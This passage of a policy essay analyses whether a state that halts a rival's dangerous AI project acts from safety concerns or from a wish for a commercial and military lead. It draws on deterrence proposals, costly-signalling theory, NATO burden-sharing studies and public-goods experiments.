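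### Does a lead make caution easier?

A lead and safety could also reinforce each other. In one simple way they are complements in the sense Cornes and Sandler require, since a commercial lead is worth nothing to a country that a runaway AI system has destroyed. Amodei went further in the ChinaTalk interview, suggesting that a lead can itself produce safety because it gives the leading country time to be careful.

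He reasoned that if the United States and China are level, each will keep going because AI has so much economic and military value. An American law that slowed domestic companies would let China move ahead, and he called that objection to regulation "absolutely correct". A country can get ahead by working faster, but this leaves less time for caution. It can also get ahead by holding its rival back, which is why he favoured export controls. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He was not confident in this approach and said it "may be futile".

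But nothing obliges the leader to spend the six months on safety. It could use the whole two years to extend its lead. American companies would also keep competing with one another, and a national lead does not give any one of them time to spare. On competition at home, Amodei argues that one law can bind every American company, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. This is a good reason to think a lead would make regulation easier to defend, but Congress would still have to pass it.

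Hendrycks and colleagues give reasons to expect both more and less caution from the state that leads in AI. They think officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. A state with a comfortable lead should have less reason to accept that risk. But they also warn that the first state to reach superintelligence might keep its advantage for years or even indefinitely, and that this prospect may override caution. A leading state close to superintelligence could therefore take greater risks than a state with no chance of getting there first.

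If each project carries a 10% risk, as assumed earlier, halting R reduces the total risk from 19% to 10%. If A then uses its lead to halve the risk from its own project, the total falls to 5%. If A instead takes more chances and doubles the risk from its project, the total rises to 20%, slightly more than before it halted R. The safety that B and C receive therefore depends on what A does next, which they have little control over. If they expected only half the safety benefit in the worked example, B would break even and C would end at −15.

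Amodei thought the two countries might restrain themselves if there were convincing evidence that AI endangered civilisation, but in January 2025 he did not think such evidence existed. Stronger evidence would also make a private gain less necessary for enforcement. If A came to value the shared safety from halting R at 101 instead of 60, it would act even without any lead.

### Is the enforcer a public benefactor?

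State A resembles a hegemon, a country much more powerful than the others. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs one. According to *Hegemonic stability theory*, he thought that small and medium-sized countries are all tempted to leave economic stability to others, and that only a hegemon has both the power and the motive to provide it alone. Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner accepted this argument about collective goods but gave more weight to how economic relations affect states' power.

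A hegemon of this kind makes the world one of Olson's privileged groups. In the worked example, A, B and C are not a privileged group if safety is the only benefit, because safety costs 100 and A values it at 60. They become one when A also expects to gain a lead. Kindleberger's hegemon and state A both act alone, but A would not act only for stability or safety.

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) separated a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* describes Snidal's benevolent leader as having far greater resources than other states and providing all of them with public goods. A coercive leader uses its strength to make others contribute. State A fits neither description well. It asks B and C for no money, but its lead makes C worse off than if nobody had acted.

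Snidal pointed out that both versions apply only to issues that are public goods. Critics of the theory have also argued that small groups of states can cooperate without a hegemon, as A, B and C would if they split the cost of halting R.

The political scientist Bruce Russett argued that many of the benefits of American hegemony after the Second World War were private goods that went particularly to the United States, and he doubted that the benefits were mainly public. He thought these private goods had helped the United States keep much of its control over outcomes. His account, which covers security as well as economics, is close to the joint-product model. It suggests that a powerful state can keep providing a shared benefit for decades without being generous, if it also gets something for itself. By the same reasoning, A might halt R but leave an equally dangerous project alone, because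 halting that one would add less than 40 to the value of A's lead.

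## How private gain makes restraint look like monopoly-seeking

When state A halts project R, states B and C can see what A did but not why. A will say that R was dangerous, but it would say the same if it only wanted the lead, so B and C learn little from the explanation. They learn more by asking whether A would have halted R even if R had been harmless.

### What the act reveals

In the worked example, halting R cost A 100 and gave it a lead worth 50. No state would pay 100 for that lead alone, so if B and C know both figures, they can conclude that A valued the extra safety at 50 or more. If the lead had been worth 120, A would have halted R whatever the danger, and B and C could infer nothing from its decision about how much it valued the extra safety.

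A lead can therefore bring about enforcement without hiding the motive only if it is worth more than the 40 that A needs before it will act, but less than 100. Within that range, the lead is enough to make A act, and A's decision still shows that it fears R. The evidence weakens towards the top of the range, since a state that gives up 100 for a lead worth 95 need only value the safety at 5.

In practice, nobody outside A's government knows what the lead is worth to it, so observers have to reason with probabilities. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that R is a serious threat. They assume that A always acts against a serious threat, and that it halts a harmless project only if the private gain alone covers the cost. They give that a probability g, which they take to be unrelated to how dangerous R is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new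 evidence, gives the chance that R was a serious threat once they have seen A act:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5g) = 1 / (1 + g)

| Chance that the gain alone covers the cost, before the act | Chance of a serious threat, after the act | Chance that the gain alone covers the cost, after the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 71% | 57% |
| 90% | 53% | 95% |

The last column measures the suspicion of monopoly-seeking. It rises because a state that would profit from acting does so whether or not the threat is real, while a state that would not profit acts only against real threats. In the middle row, seeing A halt R makes observers both more worried about R and more suspicious of A.

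However, suspicion of A is no reason to think that R was harmless. Even in the bottom row, observers become slightly more worried about R, so a government that dismisses the danger because the enforcer profits is claiming more than the evidence supports.

Observers who start out sceptical stay fairly sceptical after A acts. If they see a 20% chance that R is a serious threat and a 40% chance that the gain alone covers the cost, A's action raises their estimate of a serious threat to 38%. If they see a 90% chance that the gain covers the cost, their estimate rises only to 22%. The assumption that A always acts against a serious threat is also generous, because the temptation to free-ride is strong. If a state without a sufficient private gain acted on only half of all serious threats, the 71% in the table would fall to 64%, because more of the enforcement observers see would come from states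 that profit from it.

So low-cost measures are weaker evidence of sincere fear than high-cost ones. Export controls that cost A 20 are worth imposing if the lead is worth 50, even if R is harmless, but an air strike that costs 100 is not. Only the cost to the decision-maker matters. If chipmakers bear most of the loss from export controls, the cost to the government may be small.

Even a measure that requires a large sacrifice will persuade observers that a state isn't seeking a monopoly only if the sacrifice exceeds what the monopoly would be worth. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. If observers believe that, an air strike may look to them like a worthwhile step toward a monopoly. It would also be perverse for a government to choose a strike over export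 controls because the strike looked more sincere.

Observers can also compare how A treats different projects. If A halts R but tolerates an equally dangerous project in a country that is no commercial rival, the prospect of a lead probably influenced its decision. Denmark would have little lead to gain, so if it had the means to stop a project, its claim to be acting out of fear would be unusually convincing. But even then, the act would not show which danger it feared. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. That motive would be fear of American power, which America's allies do not share, though they would share a fear that the system might escape control.

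### Signals that a monopoly-seeker would not send

A could do something besides halting R to show that it is sincere. Political scientists call an action that a sincere state would be willing to take and an insincere one would not a "costly signal". Andrew Kydd's model of trust between states, the standard one, depends on such signals. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested the model in laboratory experiments, describe the signals it requires as costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. Scholars known as offensive realists doubt that such signals help, because they think states must always assume the worst about each other.

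The reassurance works only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The end of the Cold War is a common example. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government that planned to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up those troops.

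Suppose A can halt R with export controls that cost 20, and the lead is worth 50. If A values the extra safety at 60, it gains 90. A monopoly-seeker that puts no value on the safety gains 30. Suppose also that other states will accept the controls as sincere only if A does something else that costs it 40. The sincere state still gains 50, but the monopoly-seeker would lose 10, so it would leave R alone. Any signal that costs between 30 and 90 would distinguish the two.

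If halting R costs 100, the sincere state has only 10 left to signal its motives. A monopoly-seeker with a lead worth 120 would have 20 left, so it could match any signal the sincere state could send. A costly attack is good evidence of sincerity if observers know that the lead is worth less than the attack costs. Otherwise, the attack may leave a sincere state with too little to prove its motives.

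### Approval from a neutral body

Another way to establish a motive is to let someone else judge it. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson argues that powerful states often channel coercion through international organisations such as the United Nations Security Council because foreign leaders and publics learn something about the coercer's intentions and the policy's likely consequences when a neutral institution is involved. He defines a neutral institution as one whose members have varied and representative preferences. In his account, what leaders and publics learn determines how much support the coercer gets abroad.

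The observers in the bottom row of the table put the chance of a serious threat at 53% after seeing A act. Suppose a council approves 90% of requests to halt a serious threat and 20% of requests to halt a harmless project. Its approval would raise their estimate to 83%. If the council were made up of A's close allies and approved 80% of requests to halt harmless projects, with the same 90% rate for serious threats, its approval would raise the estimate only to 56%. The allies' approval might still be useful to A for other reasons, such as sharing the cost.

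The Security Council's membership is varied enough, but the United States and China can both veto its decisions. If either owns R or protects its owner, approval is unlikely however dangerous the project is, so observers would learn little from a refusal. A panel of scientists from many countries could at least report on the danger, although it would have less authority.

Any such panel would also need evidence, and given the observability problem that AI Frontiers describes, it might depend on what A's intelligence services chose to show it. A would have to expose some of its sources, and a public hearing would give R's owner time to hide or defend the project. If A intends to use covert sabotage, it can't ask for public approval beforehand.

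A state that sabotages an AI project anonymously also cannot reassure anyone about its motives, because it denies having made the attack. The sabotage may still deter developers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics, plausibly, that deterrence works even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack, because a developer will fear sabotage whoever is behind it.

### What an AI enforcer could offer

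Accepting equal limits on its own projects is probably the most informative signal A can send, since it removes some of the gain that others suspect A of wanting. But limits that are equal on paper can still favour the leader. If R's owner is six months behind and both sides freeze their work today, A keeps its lead for as long as the freeze lasts. If they agree instead on a ceiling that neither has reached, A gets there first but loses its lead when R's owner catches up about six months later.

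A state can regulate its own developers before other states agree to anything. If it wanted the rules anyway, it risks little by going first, but for the same reason other states will learn less from that step.

A could also let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Inspectors might learn trade secrets, or where an attack would do most damage, so a state with something to hide would be reluctant. The methods under discussion include checking where chips are located and using AI in data-centre inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections from their rivals. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this circular, because a state has to tie its threat to a limit it can monitor, and it can't monitor the limit until it has the inspections. If A opened its own sites first, its rivals might agree in return to inspections that A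 couldn't obtain by threat.

Like Barnett and Scher, Delaney suggests that governments that prefer deterrence to racing should leave their AI projects open enough for rivals to see inside and interfere. This is quite a strong signal, because a state is limited in how it can use its lead if rivals can sabotage its data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state hardened its AI projects against attack and refused both transparency and negotiation after several warnings, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The refusals would be stronger evidence of this than the hardening. Any developer has commercial reasons to protect itself from theft, so a monopoly-seeker and an ordinary company might take much the same precautions.

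Giving up the lead altogether would remove the suspicion, but it could also remove A's reason to act, leaving A to hope again that another state would halt R. If export controls could halt R for 20, A would still gain 40 after giving up the lead. A can therefore send this signal and still have a reason to act when halting R requires little sacrifice, which is also when the signal is most needed.

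A might prefer to keep its lead and promise not to abuse it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would bind a state once it had a decisive advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer affect it. He raises the possibility that the United States could forbid its AI models, in the rules that govern them, to help overthrow foreign governments. The rules would also require the models to block any attempt to build AI without this safeguard. He suspects that Washington would not want to restrict itself that much. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

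Delaney does offer one reason for optimism, which is that a state able to defeat its rival might still hold back because it could lose the gains from trade, or lose cities to a few surviving nuclear weapons. But the leading state might change its mind, and R's owner would be relying on that state's restraint for its survival.

### One-sided and reciprocal restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* envisages mutual deterrence, which differs from one state halting a rival's AI project while continuing its own. *Against racing to AGI* counts efforts to slow competitors as part of racing, but it does not count mutual deterrence as racing. It also argues that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race, since the opponent may conclude that joint restraint is impossible. One-sided enforcement could have the same effect on states that were not already racing.

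Third countries get more safety from reciprocal restraint. In the earlier example of two risky projects, halting one still leaves a 10% risk of disaster, while halting both removes the risk until somebody starts a third. Reciprocity also makes the two leading states less tempted to free-ride on each other. If each holds back only while the other does, each must contribute its own restraint to get the other's, which then works much like a private output in the joint-product model. B and C can still free-ride, but the two leaders may not need their help.

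Delaney expects that if China sabotaged American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But he thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own development in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a deal. American leaders could also avoid appearing to surrender by saying that they were slowing down because of their own safety worries.

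One analyst gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. The figures are his own judgement, and he treats the three premises as largely independent.

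MIRI reports a different result from tabletop exercises in which participants play governments. The American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's projects as they raced to develop AI. These attacks slowed development but never halted it in any exercise the author had seen, and they did not lead to uncontrolled escalation. The sample is small, as MIRI concedes, and players do not have to respond to a real attack on their country.

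Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They see the attempt to gain total dominance as the coercive act, and argue that a threat of sabotage helps preserve some balance of power. This is a good defence of a state that would not run such a project itself, but a state with a similar project would have to explain why only its rival's was aggressive.

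They also propose tying the threat to one activity, which they call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. Such a rule is easier to believe than a general promise to stop dangerous rivals, because observers can check whether the enforcer follows it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would have reason to worry if it crossed this line, since they would suffer too if it lost control.

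The rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the motive for threatening sabotage harder to judge. Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. According to an appendix, the aim of this last part, competitiveness, is to "improve relative power over other states". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, has urged American policymakers to adopt the whole strategy, partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". A Chinese official who read this could reasonably wonder whether the threat was meant to prevent a catastrophe or to protect the American lead.

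The two aims are compatible in principle, since states could compete in factories, drones and ordinary AI services while each threatened to sabotage any project that reached fully autonomous AI research. But MIRI points out that AI abilities tend to improve broadly. A model trained to be the best at programming is likely to be better at AI research too, so a state that competes hard in commercial AI moves closer to the kind of project it threatens to sabotage. The competitiveness pillar therefore undercuts the deterrence pillar, mainly by making the enforcer's restraint harder to recognise. Shared limits and inspections would reduce the problem.

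Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that deterrence can lead to such arrangements. They doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, or hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage could be that reason. For this to work, the threatening state has to offer a compliant rival something better than permanent inferiority.

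### Paying the losers

One such offer is compensation. In the worked example, C loses 5 and R's owner loses 15, so compensating both in full would take 20. A has only 10 to spare, so B would have to pay at least 10 of the 15 it gains. If each paid 10, A would break even and B would still be 5 ahead.

But B has little reason to pay. A gains 10 from halting R even if nobody compensates the losers, so B can refuse and expect A to go ahead anyway. A might say it will act only if B contributes, but B need not believe it. A's private gain solved the first free-rider problem but created a second one. If A's lead had been worth only 35, A would have needed help to cover its costs, and its threat to do nothing would have been credible.

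Payment in kind could be cheaper. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can serve additional users for little more than the cost of computing power. If A can provide services worth 20 to C and R's owner at a cost of 8, it could compensate both without B's help and still come out 2 ahead. But if the services also helped R's owner catch up and reduced the value of A's lead by more than 2, A would no longer halt R.

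Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and coordinate to prevent non-members from undercutting these commitments. Regulating their own AI would signal sincerity if it required members to give something up, and sharing could compensate states like C. But if R's owner stayed outside, it would face the restrictions without the benefits while the members kept their lead, so it could see the arrangement as one-sided enforcement by a larger group.

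A club of this kind might at least get B to contribute. Suppose A can offer B AI services that are worth 15 to B and cost A 3 to provide. The total bill, including compensation for the losers, rises to 23. If A denies access to states that do not contribute, B would pay 14 of this, since that leaves it at 16 rather than 15. A would pay the other 9 and still gain 1. But B would be paying 14 for something that costs A 3, on terms that A can set because it has removed a competitor. B may well conclude that it is dealing with a monopolist, even if A spends the money on compensation.

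More recent work on deterrence refers to shared benefits but does not settle such terms. Hendrycks and colleagues mention negotiated benefit-sharing only briefly, in their conclusion. MIRI calls for research on pairing threats with inducements and credible assurances that benefits will be shared.

Paying R's owner is the hardest part. Compensation could encourage other states to start dangerous projects just to be paid to stop them, unless it were limited to projects that already existed. R's owner would also want much of the payment in advance, because it would be giving up its project now for benefits that A might withhold later, when A's lead was larger. Advanced chips would be an attractive form of payment, but R's owner could use them to restart the project, so A would want inspections before it delivered them.

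## Tests on alliance spending, peacekeeping and laboratory groups

Economists have tested the joint-product model mainly on NATO, because its members' defence budgets are on record for every year since the 1950s. Researchers cannot observe the excludable share directly, so they look for signs of it in the budgets. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, the experimenter sets every player's gains exactly, but the players are usually students and the sums are small.

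### Did rich allies keep paying more?

Olson and Zeckhauser expected richer allies to carry heavier burdens. Economists who favoured the joint-product model expected this pattern to fade after NATO adopted flexible response in 1967.

The correlation between allies' national income and their defence burden, which is military spending as a share of that income, did fade. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, review the studies that ranked allies on both measures. Sandler and Forbes found a significant correlation between the two rankings from 1960 to 1966 and afterwards only in 1973. Khanna and Sandler extended the series to 1992 and found none after 1966. Sandler and Murdoch found none in any year from 1988 to 1999. Oneal and Elrod instead measured how much of the variation in burdens national income could explain, and found that it explained very little after 1968.

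These studies agree partly because they look at the same few countries in overlapping years. With 14 countries, a rank correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant in a one-sided test. Olson and Zeckhauser's figure for 1964 was 0.49, so a slight weakening would make the result insignificant even if rich allies still tended to pay more. Russett also found the correlation falling after 1961, six years before NATO adopted the new doctrine. There is fairly good evidence that the pattern weakened, but the evidence that private benefits caused this is weaker.

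### Separating spill-ins from income

A more direct test uses a difference in how the two models treat protection from allies. In the pure public-good model, a country treats free protection like extra income. Suppose one country has an income of 1,000 and receives defence from its allies that would have cost it 100. Another has an income of 1,050 and receives defence worth 50. If they have the same tastes and each buys some defence of its own, both should end up with the same total amount of defence, because income plus spill-ins from allies comes to 1,100 for each. Economists call this sum full income. Given full income, the split between income and spill-ins should not help predict a country's total defence.

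In the joint-product model, 100 in spill-ins is not equivalent to 100 in income, because allies' forces give a country shared protection but none of the private output it would get from its own forces.

Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?*, applied this to ten NATO allies from 1956 to 1987. They added spill-ins to income and checked whether spill-ins still had a separate effect on an ally's demand for defence. They report that the joint-product version outperformed the pure public one for all ten allies. This is the best statistical evidence for the model, but it compares only two models, and a third could fit better than either.

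The same study tested two accounts of how allies respond to one another. In the joint-product model, each ally takes the others' spending as given, which economists call Nash-Cournot behaviour. In the alternative, Lindahl behaviour, each pays a share of the cost that matches its own benefit, so the group provides the efficient amount of defence. The data supported Nash-Cournot behaviour for five of the ten allies and Lindahl behaviour for none. Private benefits may have kept defence budgets up, but there is no sign that the allies shared the cost efficiently.

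In their 1984 study of flexible response, Murdoch and Sandler related each ally's military spending to its income and to the other allies' spending the year before (spill-ins), and let the response to spill-ins shift when the doctrine changed. The coefficient on spill-ins rose for seven of nine allies. If each coefficient had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, at least seven would have risen about 9% of the time, so the count alone is only moderately persuasive. A higher coefficient also does not mean that an ally stopped free-riding. An ally that used to cut 50 cents for every extra dollar the others spent might now cut 20.

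The disagreement over when flexible response began gives an analyst two dates to choose from, seven years apart, and so a better chance of finding a break near one of them. In *The Cold War*, a university lecture that summarises the study, Harrison (2019) describes greater complementarity among members other than the United States after 1974, when the American defence secretary James Schlesinger announced a shift to flexible response. But the correlation between income and burden had lost its significance by 1967, and both findings are supposed to reflect the same doctrine.

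Complementary joint products are also just one of the reasons a country might spend more when its allies do. Another is rivalry. Harrison suggests that two countries whose military budgets rise together are behaving as rivals, whatever their leaders say in public. Greece and Turkey are the obvious case within NATO. A third possibility is that both countries are responding to the same enemy. If the Soviet Union builds more tanks, every NATO member may buy more weapons regardless of what the others do.

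*Free-riding in alliances* tries to deal with this by estimating separately how each smaller ally responded to growth in American spending and to Soviet growth beyond it, from 1956 to 1988. Most of these allies were free-riders, but the larger ones among them free-rode as much as the smaller ones, which contradicts Olson and Zeckhauser. More recent work also does not claim that private benefits ended free-riding. The literature review in *Net spills among NATO allies* describes one line of research in which allies' spending became more complementary from the early 1970s while some free-riding continued.

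### The American share

Another test of the model compares what allies pay with what they get. If most of the benefits are excludable, each ally's share of NATO's total spending should be close to its share of the benefits. Sandler and Forbes could not observe the benefits, so they estimated each ally's share from what the alliance protects. They averaged the ally's shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders, with equal weights.

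They found that burdens matched benefits more closely in 1975 than in 1960. Khanna and Sandler later used a Wilcoxon test, which compares paired figures, and could not reject a match in 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 or 1990. They did reject it for 1985, at the height of the Reagan administration's military build-up. Sandler and Murdoch could not reject a match for any year in the 1990s.

The figures for the United States alone are very different. In 1970 it accounted for 74.25% of NATO's military spending but received an estimated 34.55% of the benefits. Harrison reproduces Sandler and Hartley's estimates for three later years.

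| Year | US share of benefits | US share of spending | Gap in points | Match across all allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 34.6% | 74.3% | 39.7 | Not rejected |
| 1975 | 32.0% | 59.6% | 27.6 | Not rejected |
| 1980 | 31.1% | 55.1% | 24.0 | Not rejected |
| 1985 | 34.1% | 72.0% | 37.9 | Rejected |

The American gap was slightly larger in 1970 than in 1985, yet only the 1985 data failed the test. So the result must have depended mainly on the other allies.

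This is because the usual version of the test ranks the gaps between burden and benefit by size, then compares the ranks of the allies that pay too much with the ranks of those that pay too little. Among 14 allies, the largest gap gets rank 14 whether it is 4 percentage points or 40. Suppose the United States overpays by 40 points, one other ally overpays slightly and its gap gets rank 8, and the other twelve underpay. The overpayers' ranks add up to 22. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects a match only if that sum is 21 or less, so this mismatch would not be significant.

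In AI enforcement, the state that pays for nearly everything matters most, but these tests give its burden very little weight because they count every ally equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for studying how a typical member behaves.

The American gap may be less of a burden than it looks. The 1970 budget paid for the war in Vietnam, and American forces in Asia did little to protect European allies such as Belgium. If that spending served American interests, part of the gap reflects private benefits that GDP, population and borders do not capture. *Free-riding in alliances* argues more generally that large countries have wider military interests, so a large defence budget does not prove that small allies are free-riding. A high American share is therefore consistent with both the pure public-good model and the joint-product model, and the total budget cannot settle which is right.

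### Alliances other than NATO

NATO could also be an unusual case. Harrison cites a study by Wallace Thies of seven alliances before 1945. In five of them, including the Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance, the smaller and poorer countries tended to carry the heavier burdens. France could not defend Russia's frontier, so each country's army mostly benefited that country. The two exceptions were France's alliances with Belgium and Czechoslovakia, where French pressure on Germany protected the smaller partner directly.

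This fits the joint-product model well, since free-riding was uncommon except where one country's army could protect another. Harrison also cites the decisions by Britain and France to build their own nuclear weapons. Neither would have needed to if the American deterrent had been a perfect public good. They did not fully trust the American promise, so having their own weapons gave them a benefit that American weapons did not.

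The largest test, Alley's *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021), covers 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. It found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's total GDP free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021), the research group Alley worked with, suggests this may be because alliance security is only partly a public good or because allies bargain over who pays.

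E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* argues that bargaining influences how much allies spend. In the 1970s the United States had much more success pressing South Korea to build up its defences than Japan, although Japan hosted as many American troops and had an economy 25 times as large. South Korea shared a border with its enemy, so a threat to withdraw American troops frightened it more. West Germany was in a similar position, and it became one of NATO's highest spenders while hosting about 250,000 American troops.

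But an exposed border also gives a country a private benefit from military spending. South Korea would have gained more from its army than Japan from its own, even if Washington had made no threats. The examples therefore fit both explanations, as does a weak correlation between size and spending.

Low spending is ambiguous too. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that states with deeper bilateral defence ties spend less, but attributes this more to efficiency than to free-riding. Two countries that train together or share equipment may need to spend less to be equally safe.

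NATO budgets since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raise the same difficulty. In 2023, E-International Relations noted Poland's plan to spend at least 3% of GDP on its military but warned that increases elsewhere might stall, particularly in Germany. In June 2025 NATO members nevertheless pledged to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. This fits the joint-product model, because a national army is worth more to its own country when an invasion seems possible. But the allies also faced a common enemy and heavy American pressure, and either could have raised spending without any change in the excludable share.

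### Peacekeeping and distant missions

Peacekeeping should be a good test of the model because its benefits are more widely shared than those of territorial defence. Sandler and Shimizu argue that NATO's missions in Bosnia and Kosovo helped keep peace throughout Europe, and that members could benefit without sending anyone. They therefore expected more free-riding after the Cold War.

Burdens still matched estimated benefits throughout the 1990s, when both missions began. Sandler and Shimizu find that the two stopped matching only after 2002, and that rich allies began to carry a disproportionate share of defence spending only in 2010. When they add spending on United Nations peacekeeping and foreign aid to the defence budgets, the disproportionate share begins in 2004.

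Sandler and Shimizu attribute the change to distant missions, the war on terrorism, new weapons and NATO's enlargement. Membership rose from 16 countries to 28 between 1999 and 2009. Many of the new members were poor, and several let their defence budgets shrink after joining. Adding poor, low-spending countries to the sample would strengthen the correlation between income and burden even if none of the older members changed its behaviour. This makes it hard to attribute the change to the missions themselves.

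Some allies were also unable to contribute much. The United States spent $79 billion on military research and development in 2009, while Britain spent €2.8 billion. Sandler and Shimizu count only 13 of the 28 allies as having all-weather combat aircraft at the end of 2010. A country without such aircraft cannot fly the mission however much it values the result, although it could have bought them earlier or offered money instead. States without the means to disable a data centre would be in a similar position.

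Sandler and Shimizu's most useful finding for the joint-product model is that allies with long exposed borders or a high risk of terrorism tended to spend more on defence. The size of the economy and population to be protected mattered less for most allies. The model implies this pattern because border defence first protects the country that provides it.

Whether allies appear to free-ride also depends on which contributions a researcher counts. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* combines military budgets with peacekeeping, global health spending, support for UN environmental work and development aid, and finds that some of these encourage free-riding on allies while others inhibit it. A government that takes no part in sabotaging a rival AI project might still contribute by enforcing chip controls or paying for inspections.

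United Nations missions also offer some countries a private financial gain. The UN pays governments a standard monthly rate for each soldier they supply, so a country whose soldiers cost less than that makes money from peacekeeping. A large contribution from such a country does not necessarily mean that it cares more about the peace than others do.

### When one player profits from contributing

The closest laboratory counterpart to state A is a player who earns more by contributing, whatever the others do. For *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, Reuben and Riedl (2009) recruited 81 people in Amsterdam and put them into groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common project.

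In normal groups, each contributed token gave every member half a token. A player therefore lost half a token by contributing one, although the group gained. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen player received 1.5 tokens instead of 0.5 for every token that anyone contributed. This high-return player earned the most by contributing all 20 of their tokens. Every player knew the others' returns.

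In some groups, players only contributed. In others, they could see what each member had contributed and then spend one token to take three tokens away from someone. The table gives average contributions per round.

| | Normal, no fines | Privileged, no fines | Normal, with fines | Privileged, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group, out of 60 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 47.2 | 37.1 |
| Each low-return player, out of 20 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 9.3 |
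| High-return player, out of 20 | – | 17.0 | – | 18.4 |

Without fines, privileged groups contributed about twice as much as normal ones, which supports the claim that a gain for one member increases provision. But the low-return players contributed almost exactly as little as players in normal groups, so nearly all the extra came from the player who profited. In the worked example, B and C likewise leave the whole cost to A.

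Even the high-return player contributed an average of only 17 of 20 tokens, despite losing half a token for each one withheld. Reuben and Riedl found that high-return players contributed less after the other two had contributed little, apparently to punish them, but did not do this when they could impose fines. Reuben and Riedl also mention earlier experiments by Saijo and Nakamura in which every player profited from contributing, yet some gave less than they could, apparently out of spite. States that care about their position relative to others might pass up a gain for a similar reason.

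Fines removed the advantage of privileged groups. Contributions rose by 35 tokens in normal groups and by only 11 in privileged ones, leaving no statistically significant difference between the two. Every member contributed the full amount in 35.5% of rounds in normal groups, compared with 6.7% in privileged groups. Players fined for contributing nothing increased their contributions about twice as much in normal groups as in privileged ones.

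The low-return players also fined the high-return player, especially in the early rounds. They did not fine that player less for contributing more than the third player did. Reuben and Riedl suggest that people cannot easily tell whether a contribution is kind or selfish when the contributor profits from it. The low-return players may also have felt they did not deserve to be fined by someone who was making a profit.

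The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. If the high-return player contributes everything and the other two contribute nothing, all three earn 30 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the high-return player earns 90 and the other two still earn 30 each, so the low-return players gain nothing by contributing, even if both do. In a normal group, full contribution raises everyone's earnings from 20 to 30. Low-return players could have worked out this difference from the rules, and in the first round with fines, before anyone had paid one, they contributed only about half as much as members of normal groups.

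So the experiment is better evidence about the distribution of gains than about suspicion. The fines in the early rounds look like resentment, since players paid for them out of their own earnings. But a government may refuse to help an AI enforcer because it sees that the enforcer would receive all the extra benefit, even if it doesn't distrust the enforcer.

The experiment also differs from the joint-product model, in which the private gain comes only from a state's own effort. The high-return player also received the 1.5-token return on other players' contributions. This resembles an AI lead that grows no matter who halts the rival project, and it gave the high-return player a strong reason to push the others to contribute. When fines were available, that player's average earnings rose from 42 to 52 tokens per round, though the increase was only marginally significant, while the other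 two players' average earnings fell from 28.5 to 24.2. A state that profits from enforcement could likewise use threats to recruit helpers and leave them worse off.

### Good deeds that also pay

Psychologists have studied suspicion of mixed motives more directly. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports a series of experiments in which people judged someone who did good and also benefited from it. In one story, a man volunteered at a homeless shelter to impress a woman who worked there. Participants thought worse of him than of a man who helped out at a coffee shop for the same reason, although only the shelter volunteer had helped anyone in need.

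Newman and Cain attribute this to the comparisons people make. People compare a profitable good deed with the same deed done without profit, which makes it look worse, but when an act is merely selfish, it does not occur to them that the person could have been charitable. The penalty shrank when the researchers reminded participants that the person could have chosen to do no good at all.

In the worked example, other states might compare A with a hypothetical version of A that halted R and took no lead. They would then judge A more harshly than a state that pursued a lead through ordinary trade and did not stop a dangerous project. If they instead compared A's action with doing nothing, B would think better of A, but C would not, because the action leaves C worse off.

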